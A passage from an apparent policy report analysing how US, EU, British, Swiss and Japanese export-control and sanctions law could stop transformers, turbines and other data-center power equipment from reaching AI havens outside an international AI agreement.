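| Both changes | 10% | 18% | Subject to the EAR |

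BIS would have to make both changes to reach this turbine. It has threatened to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion of its November 2026 rule, but moving a haven to Country Group D:5 would leave the limit for ordinary equipment at 25%.

BIS would also have to list parts as well as finished equipment. A customs-code list limited to finished large transformers and gas turbines (8504.23 and 8411.82) would stop American factories from shipping them, but the American parts inside a European turbine would still need no license, so the turbine's controlled content would be 0%. The codes for parts are 8504.90 for transformers and 8411.99 for this kind of turbine. If BIS added them, spare parts for a hospital's turbine would need licenses too, and the humanitarian exceptions would have to cover more goods.

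The manufacturer could get back to the 10% limit by replacing $4 million of the $9 million in American parts, assuming the replacements cost the same. It could start with pumps, valves and cables, and keep any American parts that were hard to copy.

#### Spare parts, software and subsidiaries

The de minimis rule only exempts American parts that ship with the foreign machine. An American spare part sent a year later is a US-origin item, as is American software the manufacturer sends separately. Either could need a license even if the machine did not.

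US export controls can also apply to software keys, the codes that let a customer use a product or keep using it when a subscription runs out. Under section 734.19, BIS treats a key like the software or hardware it unlocks. If BIS imposes a license requirement after the original sale, later keys need a license too. A haven that has already installed American network switches could therefore be unable to renew their software lawfully.

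A turbine made in an American company's French factory is not subject to the EAR merely because the parent is American. But Part 734 notes that Treasury sanctions can forbid some exports by US-owned foreign companies regardless of the de minimis rule. If the President used emergency powers against the haven, the Treasury could probably stop the French factory's sale, however little US content the turbine contained.

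### How foreign direct product rules work

A foreign direct product rule depends on how a factory made an item, so the item may contain no American parts at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a direct product as the immediate product of using some technology or software. An exporter has to work through three questions:

1. **Product scope.** Is the item a direct product of specified US technology or software? If not, did it come from a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is itself such a direct product? Some versions also limit the kinds of item that qualify.
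2. **Destination or end-user scope.** Does the exporter know that the item is going to a specified country, company or use?
3. **License requirement.** Does another part of the EAR require a license for it?

In a 2022 rule (Federal Register, 2022), BIS more clearly separated the tests for US jurisdiction from the license requirement for listed companies. It gathered the tests in Part 734 and moved the license requirement out of a footnote.

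The separation matters for the supercomputer version, which can cover any foreign-made item that helps to operate a supercomputer in China. That could include a Korean transformer, but the matching license requirement, in section 744.23, doesn't cover transformers. The transformer could therefore still ship without a license unless BIS sent its manufacturer an is-informed letter.

The main versions differ a great deal in what they cover:

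| Version | Foreign products covered | US technology that counts | Destination or buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Items that the control list restricts for national security | Technology controlled for national security | Country Groups D:1, E:1 and E:2 |
| Russia | Items with an ECCN, or in supplement 6 or 7 to Part 746 | Any category of the control list | Russia, Belarus and occupied Crimea |
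| Iran | Items with an ECCN in Categories 3 to 9, or in supplement 7 | Categories 3 to 9 | Iran or its government |
| Advanced computing | Advanced chips and related computers and electronics | Categories 3 to 5 | Worldwide |
| Chipmaking tools (two rules) | Specified tools | Category 3 | Macau and Group D:5; footnote 5 companies; advanced chip plants |
| Supercomputer | Any item | Categories 3 to 5 | Supercomputers in China or Macau |
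| Entity List, footnote 1 | Any item | Categories 3 to 5, except encryption | Companies with this footnote |
| Entity List, footnote 3 | Any item | Any category | Russian and Belarusian military users and their suppliers |
| Entity List, footnote 4 | Any item | Categories 3 to 5 | Companies with this footnote |

Categories 3 to 5 are electronics, computers, and telecommunications and information security. Two other versions cover military and spacecraft items. The April 2026 text also had a version for AI model weights, but in November BIS removed the ECCN that version relied on.

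In November 2024, the advanced-computing version applied only to certain country groups and to companies based in Macau or Group D:5, but it now applies worldwide. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept that scope in November 2026 while rescinding most of the AI Diffusion Rule. A foreign-made AI chip shipped to a haven can therefore be subject to the EAR, although the transformer that powers it normally is not.

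### Why the Russia rule misses a foreign transformer

The foreign direct product rule for Russia does not cover an ordinary transformer made in Korea. This is a gap in what otherwise looks like the obvious model for controls on a haven, since the Russia controls apply to a whole country and require licenses for thousands of ordinary products.

The transformer is EAR99, so it has no ECCN, and the foreign direct product rule could cover it only if it appeared in supplement 6 or 7 to Part 746. Supplement 6 is mostly chemicals, biological materials and specialized manufacturing equipment, and supplement 7 is mostly electronics and engines of the kinds found in drones. Large transformers are on the much longer list of customs codes in supplement 4, but the rule does not refer to that list. An American factory therefore needs a license to send a large transformer to Russia, while a Korean factory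 using no American parts does not need one from BIS, though it still has to obey South Korean law.

The exclusion of ordinary goods goes back to the first months of the war. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign Direct Product (FDP) and De Minimus Rules* (2022) described the country-wide rule as covering foreign-made items "not designated EAR99". BIS later added the supplements, which brought in some EAR99 goods but not all of them.

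US rules could reach two kinds of foreign-made equipment. The Russia rule can cover a foreign-made network switch because the switch has an ECCN, usually 5A991. The de minimis rule could cover a foreign transformer with more than 25% American parts, because the parts themselves need a license for Russia.

The footnote 3 version isn't limited to particular products. BIS could claim jurisdiction over the same Korean transformer if it went to a Russian military user with that footnote and the factory had used the right kind of American technology.

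### American know-how in a German turbine

The simplest way for the US to claim jurisdiction over a German turbine would be to argue that its manufacturer used American turbine technology. ECCN 9E003 controls much of the know-how for a turbine's hottest parts, so the manufacturer would find it hard to argue that the technology is ordinary.

None of the current rules would cover the turbine's shipment to a haven. The national security version applies only if the finished turbine is on the control list for national security reasons, and an industrial turbine is EAR99. Footnote 4 does not cover turbine technology because it belongs to Category 9. Footnote 3 does cover it, but BIS can use that footnote only for Russian and Belarusian military users and procurement networks.

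BIS would therefore need a new rule, and even then the phrase "direct product" might not cover a whole turbine. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022) considers a phone whose engineers used American software, and says that the direct product would usually be the phone's design. By the same reasoning, the direct product of know-how for casting blades is a blade, not the turbine that contains it. A careful drafter would name turbines with such blades explicitly.

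The theory would also apply unevenly to companies. It would easily cover a factory that builds turbines under an American license, as did some of the European firms that Washington tried to stop from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982. A manufacturer that developed its own blades would be outside the rule.

The existing rules protect know-how better than equipment. The most sensitive parts of 9E003 have no de minimis level, so German turbine blade designs that draw on American ones stay subject to the EAR however little they borrow. That could stop a German company from teaching a haven's engineers to make blades, but it would not stop the company from selling them a turbine.

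### An American oscilloscope in a Korean factory

BIS has a better argument for jurisdiction based on the instruments used to test the equipment. Manufacturers test every large transformer at high voltage before it leaves the factory, and they need electronic instruments to record the results. A Korean factory might, for example, use an American-designed oscilloscope.

Section 734.9 defines a "major component" of a plant as equipment that is essential to producing an item, "including testing" equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reexports and Offshore Transactions* likewise counts inspection, testing and quality assurance as stages of production. BIS's 2022 answers remove several other possible defenses:

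- A "plant" does not have to be a chip factory.
- The Entity List rule covers any item that meets the test, and is not limited to chips.
- An EAR99 product that owes nothing to American technology can still qualify if covered equipment produced it, and that includes test equipment.
- American-designed test equipment counts whether an American or a foreign factory built it.

The oscilloscope would probably fall under 3A992, an entry for general electronic equipment. The know-how for making it would fall under 3E991, one of the technology entries that count for footnotes 1, 3 and 4. If BIS listed a haven's data-center company with footnote 4, and that company ordered the transformer, the Korean factory would need a BIS license to ship it, even if the transformer had no American parts and no American design.

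Section 734.9 limits footnote 3 to Russian and Belarusian parties but sets no such limit for footnote 4, which BIS has used mainly for Chinese companies working on supercomputers and AI chips. BIS would have to publish the listing but would not have to write a new foreign direct product rule.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the American oscilloscope is "essential". The Korean manufacturer could say that it isn't, because a Japanese one would do just as well. BIS could answer that the test is essential and that this instrument performs it. BIS has told companies to look at what the equipment does in the production process, which favors its answer, but it declined to publish a list of qualifying equipment. Its published examples concern chips, phones, cameras and earphones. Applying the rule to a transformer would go well beyond those examples, even if the wording allows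 it.

BIS has already applied the term "plant" to something much less conventional than a transformer factory. Its former rule on model weights treated a foreign data center's AI chips as a plant, or a major component of one, and the trained model as their product.

#### Buyers, middlemen and earlier sales

The footnote applies only if the factory knows that the listed company is a party to the sale, or that the transformer will go into equipment the company has made, bought or ordered. If the utility was the buyer, BIS would have to name it too, as with an ordinary listing. The suspended BIS rule on affiliates would have extended the footnotes to listed companies' affiliates.

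Selling through a middleman would be risky for the factory. BIS has said that a supplier who knows some of its goods will go into products for a footnote 1 company, but doesn't know which goods, should ask its customer. Without an answer, it said, the supplier needs a license for all of the goods. A Korean factory that sold transformers to a builder of prefabricated substations could face the same problem if one of the builder's customers was listed.

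US rules would have less effect on equipment already in the haven. BIS said that the footnote 1 rule did not require a license to service items lawfully exported before the rule began, though a replacement part might need one. Foreign engineers could therefore keep servicing a turbine exported before then until it needed a part that the rule covered.

#### A letter instead of a listing

Section 734.9(a)(3) may offer a shortcut to reaching foreign-made equipment. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company, by letter or by amending the EAR, that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR "pursuant to" that section and need a license. This power is recent and does not appear in BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), which gives the November 2024 text.

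On a narrow reading, BIS can use such a letter only to settle whether an item meets one of the existing tests. On a broad reading, it could also extend the rules to items that meet none of them. The narrow reading fits the words "pursuant to" better, and it would not let BIS reach a German turbine sold to an unlisted buyer. Still, a manufacturer that received a letter might comply before disputing it, especially if it had American customers.

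### Chips in the controller

The broadest theory relies on the chips in modern equipment. Turbines and chillers have electronic controllers, and many large transformers have electronic monitors. Nearly all the chips in these controllers and monitors come from factories that use some American-derived equipment.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a version of this theory for chipmaking tools in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Under the two new rules, a foreign-made tool meets the product test if it contains a single chip from a plant with the specified American-derived equipment. Equipment that only tests or packages the chip can be enough. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that BIS made matching changes to the de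 minimis rule, so a US-origin chip in the tool has the same effect.

Those rules cover only specified tools, so they cannot reach a turbine. The November 2024 text had no clause about what an item contains, which suggests that BIS needed to write one before it could claim jurisdiction on that basis. BIS had also said in 2022 that a covered part does not necessarily bring the larger product under US jurisdiction. BIS would need another new rule to claim jurisdiction over the turbine because of the chips inside it.

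But if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS may not need jurisdiction over the turbine itself. In a 2022 answer, BIS considered a company that wants to send a footnote 1 buyer a product that is outside the EAR but contains foreign-made components that the EAR covers. BIS said that someone must first get a license for the components, because they will go into equipment that the listed company is buying. Without that license, General Prohibition 10 bars the manufacturer from using or selling the components for that purpose.

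Footnote 4 has the same wording. A German manufacturer could therefore be free to sell a turbine to a listed data-center company but need a license to put the chips in the turbine's controller. There may be a gap for chips already in the manufacturer's warehouse when the order arrived, since nobody knew about the listed buyer when the manufacturer acquired them. BIS's answer does not cover that case.

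A rule based on chips would be awkward to defend, because control over a $50 million machine would depend on a part worth a few dollars. It would also work better for turbines than for transformers. A transformer is mostly steel, copper and insulation, and it can run without its electronic monitor, so the Korean factory could leave the monitor out and let the haven fit a Chinese one. A turbine cannot run without a controller, and its manufacturer would probably be reluctant to guarantee a turbine fitted with another company's controller.

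### What a rule for havens would contain

To cover every buyer in a haven, BIS could adapt the Russia rule. It would name the haven as a destination and list large transformers, large turbines and their parts by customs code in a short supplement. It would count technology from every category of the control list, as the Russia rule does, so that either the oscilloscope or the turbine know-how could bring equipment under the rule. It would also put the license requirement in Part 746, so that American parts would count under the de minimis rule.

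A November 2026 BIS rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. According to BIS, the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor. A rule aimed at AI havens could use the same procedure to name countries for controls on transformers.

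A clause about embedded chips would make the rule much broader, and BIS would be wise to leave it out at first. The test-equipment theory already covers many factories, and the chip clause would provoke far more opposition from the governments whose cooperation the United States needs.

Congress could also write the rule itself. The 2024 rule on Iran, as published by FR Tracker, implements a statute that made certain foreign-produced items subject to the EAR when they are going to Iran. A similar statute for havens would largely answer Teter's argument that ECRA does not let BIS create new jurisdiction over foreign goods. It would not answer Teter's objection based on international law, and supplier countries that had not agreed to the rule would still be angry.

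### Would foreign factories comply?

A Korean manufacturer might face conflicting obligations. Under section 734.12, obeying foreign law does not excuse anyone from the EAR, so neither a contract nor a Korean government order would be a defense under US law. A manufacturer with large American customers would probably give up one sale to a haven rather than risk being put on the Entity List.

Proving a violation would be difficult. Exporters make the de minimis calculation themselves, and BIS normally sees it only if it investigates. Suppliers can sign a certificate showing whether a foreign direct product rule may apply, but they are not required to. BIS can carry out checks abroad, but it must respect local law as far as possible. To use the oscilloscope theory, BIS would need to show which instruments had tested a particular transformer. The factory's test report might name them, but neither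 the factory nor the haven would have much reason to hand it over.

Even an honest manufacturer could change its test equipment. Replacing every American-derived chip in a turbine would be very hard, but replacing a few instruments in a test hall would cost little compared with a large transformer. A factory could keep one test bay free of American designs and use it for sensitive orders. The theory might therefore work well against the first few shipments and then lose much of its effect.

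The same legal test would apply to a Chinese factory with an American oscilloscope. But BIS would have little to threaten that factory with if it sold nothing in the United States and could buy its instruments in China.

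## What could the European Union, Britain and Switzerland restrict?

European governments could stop a German turbine or a Swedish transformer from going to an AI haven without basing their jurisdiction on oscilloscopes or controller chips, because the factory is on their own territory. The EU's strongest tool is sanctions, which can cover any goods but need the consent of all 27 member states. A member state can also act alone if it can describe the haven's data center as a threat to public security. Britain could act within days. Switzerland would probably have to wait for the EU or another major trading partner to act first.

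### The EU's catch-all control

The EU's main export-control law is *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), known as the Dual-Use Regulation. Its definition of dual-use items is broad enough to include a transformer, because army bases also need electricity. Items listed in Annex I always need a license to leave the EU, while unlisted items need one only if a more specific article applies.

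Article 4 works much like an American is-informed letter. The exporter needs a license once its national authority has told it that an unlisted item is or may be intended for one of three uses:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them;
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone exported from the EU illegally.

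An exporter that already knows of such a use must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a license.

A commercial data center fits none of these uses, and even a military one might not. The Regulation defines "military end-use" as building an item into military goods, using production or test equipment to make or maintain them, or using unfinished products in a factory that makes them. A transformer that powers an army's AI data center is not used in any of these ways. The first restricted use is wider because it covers anything used "in connection with" developing the weapons, so it could include a transformer for a data center used to design nuclear warheads.

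Member states may extend Article 4 to exporters who suspect a forbidden use. A notice of national measures in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) shows that 16 of the 27 have done so, though Belgium only in part. Germany and France have not. The extension would hardly matter for a haven, because the same three uses remain forbidden.

Like US law, the Regulation also leaves a gap over services. Its definition of technical assistance includes repairs and maintenance, but Article 8 controls such assistance only when it relates to listed items intended for one of the same three uses. Seven member states, again counting Belgium, have extended the control to unlisted items, but none has added a new use. A German engineer would therefore not need a license under Article 8 to service a turbine at a haven's commercial data center.

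Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, could add a fourth use to Article 4, such as training AI models in breach of an international agreement. They could do this after the evaluation of the whole Regulation that the European Commission announced in *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). Public comments close on October 15, 2026, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). But the last reform began with a review in 2011 and took effect in September 2021, so a haven could finish several data centers before the next reform takes effect.

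### What one member state can do alone

Article 9 is more useful. It lets a member state ban exports of unlisted dual-use items, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security, "including the prevention of acts of terrorism", or human rights. The government must notify the Commission and the other member states of the measure and its precise reasons, but it does not need their approval.

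Nineteen member states have reported Article 9 measures. Some have only a general power, while others have lists with quite ordinary goods on them:

- Germany requires a license for trucks with three or more axles and a maximum weight above 20 tons if they are going to Iran.
- Italy has required one since July 2023 for piston engines usable in aircraft, and their parts, going to Armenia, Iran, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan.
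- Finland can require one for any unlisted dual-use item whose intended use significantly endangers public security or Finland's national security.
- Lithuania bans dozens of classes of goods, identified by customs code, from leaving through its road crossings with non-EU countries.

Lithuania's list, adopted in June 2023, already covers transformers of every size (8504), switchgear (8535 to 8538) and network switches (8517), but not gas turbines (8411) or chillers (8418). Lithuania's only non-EU neighbours are Russia and Belarus. The ban applies only to goods that cross the border by road, so it does not cover a transformer that leaves by ship.

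A government that wanted to restrict sales to a haven could combine these models by copying Lithuania's transformer code and limiting the requirement to one named country, as Germany does with trucks. Finland might not need a list, but its officials would have to show that the use of a particular transformer endangered public security.

Germany has another power that might cover services. Section 6 of its Foreign Trade and Payments Act lets the government restrict individual transactions and actions to avert a danger to, among other things, Germany's essential security interests or foreign relations. An order under that section could in principle forbid a maintenance contract as well as a sale. The order lapses after six months unless the government replaces it with an ordinance, so it is better suited to stopping one shipment than to isolating a haven for years.

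### How the Dutch controlled chip tools

The Netherlands has made the most prominent use of Article 9. On June 23, 2023, its trade minister signed an order requiring a license to export certain advanced chipmaking machines. The government gazette, the Staatscourant, published it a week later as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), and it took effect on September 1.

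In the order's explanatory note, the Dutch government argued that chips made with these machines could contribute to advanced weapons, so uncontrolled exports affected public security, including "international peace and stability" (translated). It added, vaguely, that exports could have other significant effects on the long-term security interests of the Netherlands and its allies. It considered the measure proportionate, partly because of the country's exceptional position in the chip industry. It expected 24 license applications at first and then about 20 a year, from a very small number of companies.

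Later changes took effect faster. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) reports that the minister announced an extension of the controls to more lithography machines on Friday, September 6, 2024. The extension took effect the next day, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls; ASML Expects No Impact* (2024). A rule introduced that quickly would leave a haven no time to rush through an order.

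Export controls on transformers would be harder to justify than the Dutch controls on chipmaking machines. The Dutch could point to military uses of the chips, and buyers had few other sources for the best machines. A haven that could not buy a Dutch or German transformer might buy a Chinese one, so the manufacturer could argue that the control cost it a sale and protected nobody. As with the Dutch controls, there would be few license applications, because a requirement limited to one country would affect few orders.

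### Whether evading an AI agreement threatens public security

A manufacturer that lost a sale could go to a national court, which could ask the EU Court of Justice what "public security" means. The leading case is the Court's *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (*Werner*, 1995). Werner had installed a repair shop with a foundry in Libya and wanted to supply it with a vacuum furnace. In September 1991 Germany began requiring licenses to export such furnaces to Libya because it feared they would help Libya's missile program. It refused Werner's application.

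The Court held that a government cannot escape EU trade rules by calling a measure foreign policy. The EU controls trade policy toward outside countries, so a member state needs specific EU authorization to restrict exports. But the general export regulation then in force allowed restrictions for reasons of public security, which the Court read to include external as well as internal security. A state's security may suffer if an export seriously damages its foreign relations or endangers peace between countries.

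On the same day, the Court decided *Leifer* (1995), a criminal case about exports to Iraq. It held that when public security is under threat, a government may require the exporter to prove that goods are for civil use. The government may also refuse a license because the goods are objectively suitable for military use, depending on circumstances such as the political situation in the destination country.

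These judgments would help a government that had signed an AI agreement, because it could argue that supplying a haven would seriously damage its relations with the other signatories and that a model trained there could endanger everyone. The Court also remarked in *Werner* that it is becoming harder to separate one state's security from that of the international community.

The manufacturer's best argument is that both cases concerned goods with a plausible military use in a dangerous country. It could easily prove that a transformer sent to a haven is for civil use, because a commercial data center is a civil use. In other areas of EU law, the Court has required a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and it also asks whether a restriction is proportionate. A government whose own companies were training similar models would struggle to meet either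 test.

The government would probably win if a widely signed agreement were in force and there were evidence of dangerous training in the haven. Without an agreement, it would be asking the Court to treat a disagreement about technology policy as a security threat.

A member state could also fall back on Article 10 of the EU's current general export rules, Regulation 2015/479, because Article 4(8) of the Dual-Use Regulation preserves national measures under it. Article 10 allows restrictions on grounds of public security, public policy, or the protection of human life and health. For an agreement meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, protecting life may be a more natural argument than public security, and the state could make it without treating the transformer as a dual-use item.

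### Getting from one country to 27

If Sweden alone required an export license for large transformers, a haven could order them from Germany or Spain. Article 10 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets other member states require licenses based on Sweden's list. Once the Commission has published that list, the German authority can tell a German exporter that its transformer is or may be intended for a use that raises public-security or human-rights concerns. The exporter then needs a German license, even though Germany has not listed transformers itself.

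This route is fairly new. The Commission published the first compilation of national lists on October 20, 2023, according to the University of Liège (2023). It also doesn't require any government to act. The wording refers to another member state's license requirement, so a complete ban like Lithuania's might not count as one. Sweden would do better to require licenses and refuse them than to ban exports outright.

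Goods also move freely inside the EU. A Swedish factory could sell a transformer to a dealer in another member state, which could then export it. The Dutch order on chip tools explicitly excludes transfers within the EU. Article 11 lets a member state require a license for such a transfer if the seller or the authority knows that the goods will leave the EU, their export would need a license, and nobody will process them on the way. Fourteen member states have reported using this option, counting Belgium's partial measure. Germany is one of them, but France, Italy and Spain are not.

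Adding transformers to Annex I would remove these differences. The Commission can amend that list by a "delegated act", which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Much of the Dutch chip-tool list moved into Annex I this way. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) withdrew one Dutch list and shortened another because the EU had taken over the items. The Commission had adopted the change on September 8 and published it on November 14. The University of Liège (2025) notes that the Commission's change included controls that the EU's members supported but the international export-control groups could not agree on unanimously.

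The Commission has limited discretion over the control list, because the Regulation's preamble ties changes to commitments that member states have accepted in export-control groups or "by ratification of relevant international treaties". A ratified AI treaty that required controls on transformers could therefore support listing them, while a political declaration would be a weaker basis. The Commission's power to adopt these acts also lasts only five years at a time, and it requested another term in July 2026 in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

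Annex I cannot target the haven alone, however. It requires licenses for exports to every country outside the EU, although general licenses simplify sales to close partners. A hospital in Brazil would have to wait for a license, just as a data center in the haven would. Most applicants would eventually get their licenses. In 2024, member states authorized €77.6 billion of dual-use exports and refused 487 transactions.

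### Sanctions under Article 215

Sanctions avoid the argument over dual use. The Council first adopts a foreign-policy decision, which needs unanimity, although a government can abstain without blocking it. Under Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council then passes a regulation that binds companies directly, which needs only a qualified majority. *The Reform of Common Rules on Exports of Dual-Use Goods* (Koutrakos, 2000) describes the same contrast between majority voting in trade policy and unanimity in foreign policy.

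Article 215 allows the EU to reduce or cut off economic relations with a country, even without an arms embargo or a military use for the goods. Courts are unlikely to block such restrictions. In a 2017 case brought by the Russian oil company Rosneft, the Court of Justice upheld the EU's sanctions on Russia and gave the Council broad discretion over political and economic choices.

The EU can impose sanctions very quickly when its member governments agree. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Joint Proposal for a Council Regulation* (2022) is dated February 24, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the Council adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/328* (2022) the next day. Officials had prepared for weeks, and a war on the EU's border is an unusually strong reason to agree. The ban on most Russian oil imports took about a month that spring, because Hungary held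 out for an exemption for pipeline oil. If a haven supplied gas to one or two member states, they might delay sanctions against it in the same way.

#### The lists for Russia

The Russian sanctions show how such a regulation could treat power equipment. In its original form, *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2014) restricted dual-use goods for military users and some technology for the oil industry. Its preamble made clear that dual-use exports for civilian purposes could continue. The lists grew after the 2022 invasion, and two of the annexes matter most here:

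- **Annex VII** covers goods that could strengthen Russia's armed forces or technology, mainly electronics. Network equipment belongs here.
- **Annex XXIII**, which the EU added in April 2022, covers goods that could strengthen Russian industry and identifies them by customs code. It is the natural place for civilian transformers, gas turbines, high-voltage switchgear and cooling machinery.

The EU has extended Annex XXIII several times and given some goods their own transition periods. The date an export ban takes effect therefore depends on the exact customs code, and bans on two sizes of transformer can start months apart. For an AI haven, the Council could write a much shorter annex listing the codes for large transformers, large turbines and their parts.

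The article that bans exports of the goods in Annex XXIII also bans technical assistance, brokering and financing connected with them. A similar ban for the haven would close the maintenance gap, because a German company could not repair a turbine the haven already had or sell it a new one. National authorities can make exceptions for medical and humanitarian needs. A regulation on power equipment would have to extend those exceptions to the public grid.

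EU sanctions bind EU citizens and companies wherever they are, and anyone doing business inside the EU. They do not directly bind a European manufacturer's subsidiary set up under foreign law. Since June 2024, the EU's sanctions on Russia have required the parent company to make its best efforts to stop such a subsidiary from undermining the sanctions. But if the subsidiary were in a country that backed the haven, local law might support it against its parent.

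#### The "no re-export to Russia" clause

EU law has no general equivalent of American reexport controls. A buyer in a third country can normally resell a European transformer without approval from anyone in Europe. The EU responded in December 2023 by requiring exporters to address resale in their contracts.

Since March 20, 2024, exporters of certain goods have had to forbid buyers to reexport them to Russia or for use there. The contract must include an adequate remedy for a breach, such as a penalty payment, and the exporter must report any breach it learns of. Sales to close partners, including the United States and Japan, are exempt, and older contracts had a transition period.

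The clause applies to aviation goods, jet fuel, firearms and a list of items that often turn up in Russian weapons. Customs code 8517.62, which includes network switches, is on that list, but large transformers and industrial turbines are not. A version for havens could easily include both. It would cost exporters little, but it would depend on honest buyers or on remedies severe enough to deter dishonest ones. Siemens, for example, sold turbines for use in mainland Russia that ended up in Crimea.

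The EU can also restrict exports of sensitive goods to countries that pass them on. A June 2023 regulation describes these restrictions as "exceptional, last-resort measures" for third countries with a continuing and particularly high risk of circumvention. The same approach could stop transformers from going to a haven's neighbor, but the neighbor's hospitals and factories would lose their supply too.

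### Britain

Britain can move faster than the EU because it needs approval only from its own ministers and Parliament. Some of the equipment is also made in Britain, including the small industrial gas turbines that Siemens Energy builds in Lincoln.

The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers control any kind of goods, but normally only for limited purposes. These include carrying out an international obligation and preventing harm to British security or to peace and stability in any region. A binding AI agreement that required members to deny electrical transformers to havens would clearly satisfy the first purpose. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would not, because its export article omits transformers, so ministers would have to rely on a security argument.

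Britain's end-use controls on unlisted goods cover weapons of mass destruction and military uses. Since 2022 the military control has applied to goods for the armed forces, police or security services of an embargoed country if the government has informed the exporter. This is wider than the EU's definition, and it could stop a transformer meant for an embargoed army's data center, but not one meant for a commercial data center.

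Sanctions would be a better choice. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 lets ministers make regulations to further a foreign policy objective. The regulations can take effect at once, but both Houses of Parliament must approve them within 28 days. They can cover services as well as goods, and they bind British citizens and companies abroad. Britain added a schedule of *Critical-industry goods and critical-industry technology* to its Russia sanctions on March 1, 2022, five days after the invasion of Ukraine.

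In May 2025 the British government announced a new end-use control for exports with a high risk of diversion to a sanctioned country. It is meant to let officials intervene even when the declared destination is not sanctioned. The control could help stop a dealer in a neighboring country from reselling equipment to the haven, but only if Britain had already sanctioned the haven.

Unlike in the rest of the United Kingdom, the EU's Dual-Use Regulation applies directly in Northern Ireland, according to the British government's notice to exporters *NTE 2021/12* (2021). Exporters there have to follow it as well as British sanctions.

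### Switzerland

Switzerland matters because Hitachi Energy, one of the world's largest transformer manufacturers, has its headquarters in Zurich. But the company has factories in many countries, and a Swiss export ban would not stop a transformer made at its plant in Ludvika, Sweden, because that would be a Swedish export.

Switzerland's Goods Control Act of 1996 covers dual-use and military goods, and its lists largely follow those of the international export-control groups. The controls on unlisted goods mainly concern weapons of mass destruction. An ordinary transformer for a commercial data center is therefore outside these controls until Switzerland supports an international measure that covers it.

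The Embargo Act of 2002 covers a wider range of goods, but the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, can use it only to carry out sanctions already ordered by the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or Switzerland's most important trading partners. EU sanctions would qualify. Switzerland does not have to adopt them, but it can do so quickly. On February 28, 2022, it announced that it would adopt the EU's first measures against Russia.

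The sanctions must also serve to secure compliance with international law. A haven could argue, with good reason, that a country that never signed the AI agreement does not break it by hosting a data center. The Federal Council could answer that the haven was violating another duty, such as the duty not to let its territory be used to seriously harm other states, but that would be a new application of an old principle. A Security Council resolution would remove the doubt about whether this condition was met.

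If the Embargo Act did not cover the case, the Federal Council could use Article 184 of the constitution, which lets it issue temporary ordinances to protect Switzerland's interests in foreign relations. It would not have to wait for others to act first, although Switzerland's neutrality would give it political reasons to wait.

### The routes side by side

The speeds below assume that the governments concerned want to act, and they exclude the time needed to negotiate an AI agreement.

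| Route | Legal trigger | Who decides | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 4 notice | Weapons of mass destruction, military end use under an arms embargo, or parts for illegally exported arms | National authority | Days, but a commercial data center does not qualify |
| EU Article 9 list | Public security or human rights | One member state | One day to a few months |
| EU Article 10 notice | Another member's published license requirement, plus a public-security or human-rights concern | National authority | Days after the Commission publishes the list |
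| EU Annex I entry | Commitments under a treaty or export-control group | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Months |
| EU sanctions | A foreign-policy decision | All 27 governments, then the Council by qualified majority | One day to several months |
| British Export Control Act | An international obligation, or a listed harm such as a threat to security | Ministers | Weeks |
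| British sanctions | A foreign policy objective, among other purposes | Ministers, with later approval by Parliament | Days |
| Swiss Goods Control Act | International controls that Switzerland supports | Federal Council | Months after others agree |
| Swiss Embargo Act | Sanctions by the UN, the OSCE or main trading partners, to secure compliance with international law | Federal Council | Days to weeks after others act |
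| Swiss constitution, Article 184 | Protecting Swiss interests in foreign relations | Federal Council | Days, but only temporary |

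## What could Japan, South Korea and China restrict?

All three could stop their own factories from supplying an AI haven. Japan's law suits the purpose best because one article lets the government restrict any goods to carry out a treaty. Japan already uses that article to ban the sale of transformers to Russia. South Korea's controls on Russia cover more than a thousand items, but they are based on a risk of military use that a commercial data center may not pose. China has the broadest powers but may not want to use them.

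### Japan's lists and catch-all controls

Japan matters most for gas turbines, since Mitsubishi Heavy Industries is one of the few companies that build the largest ones. Japanese exports come under the *Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (1949), which starts from the principle that the government should permit exports with the minimum of restrictions (Article 47, translated by Japanese Law Translation).

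Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) runs the country's export controls. Its list has 15 categories of weapons and dual-use goods, most of them copied from the international export-control groups, and a 16th catch-all category. Ordinary transformers and turbines could therefore need a security license only under the catch-all, which concerns weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons.

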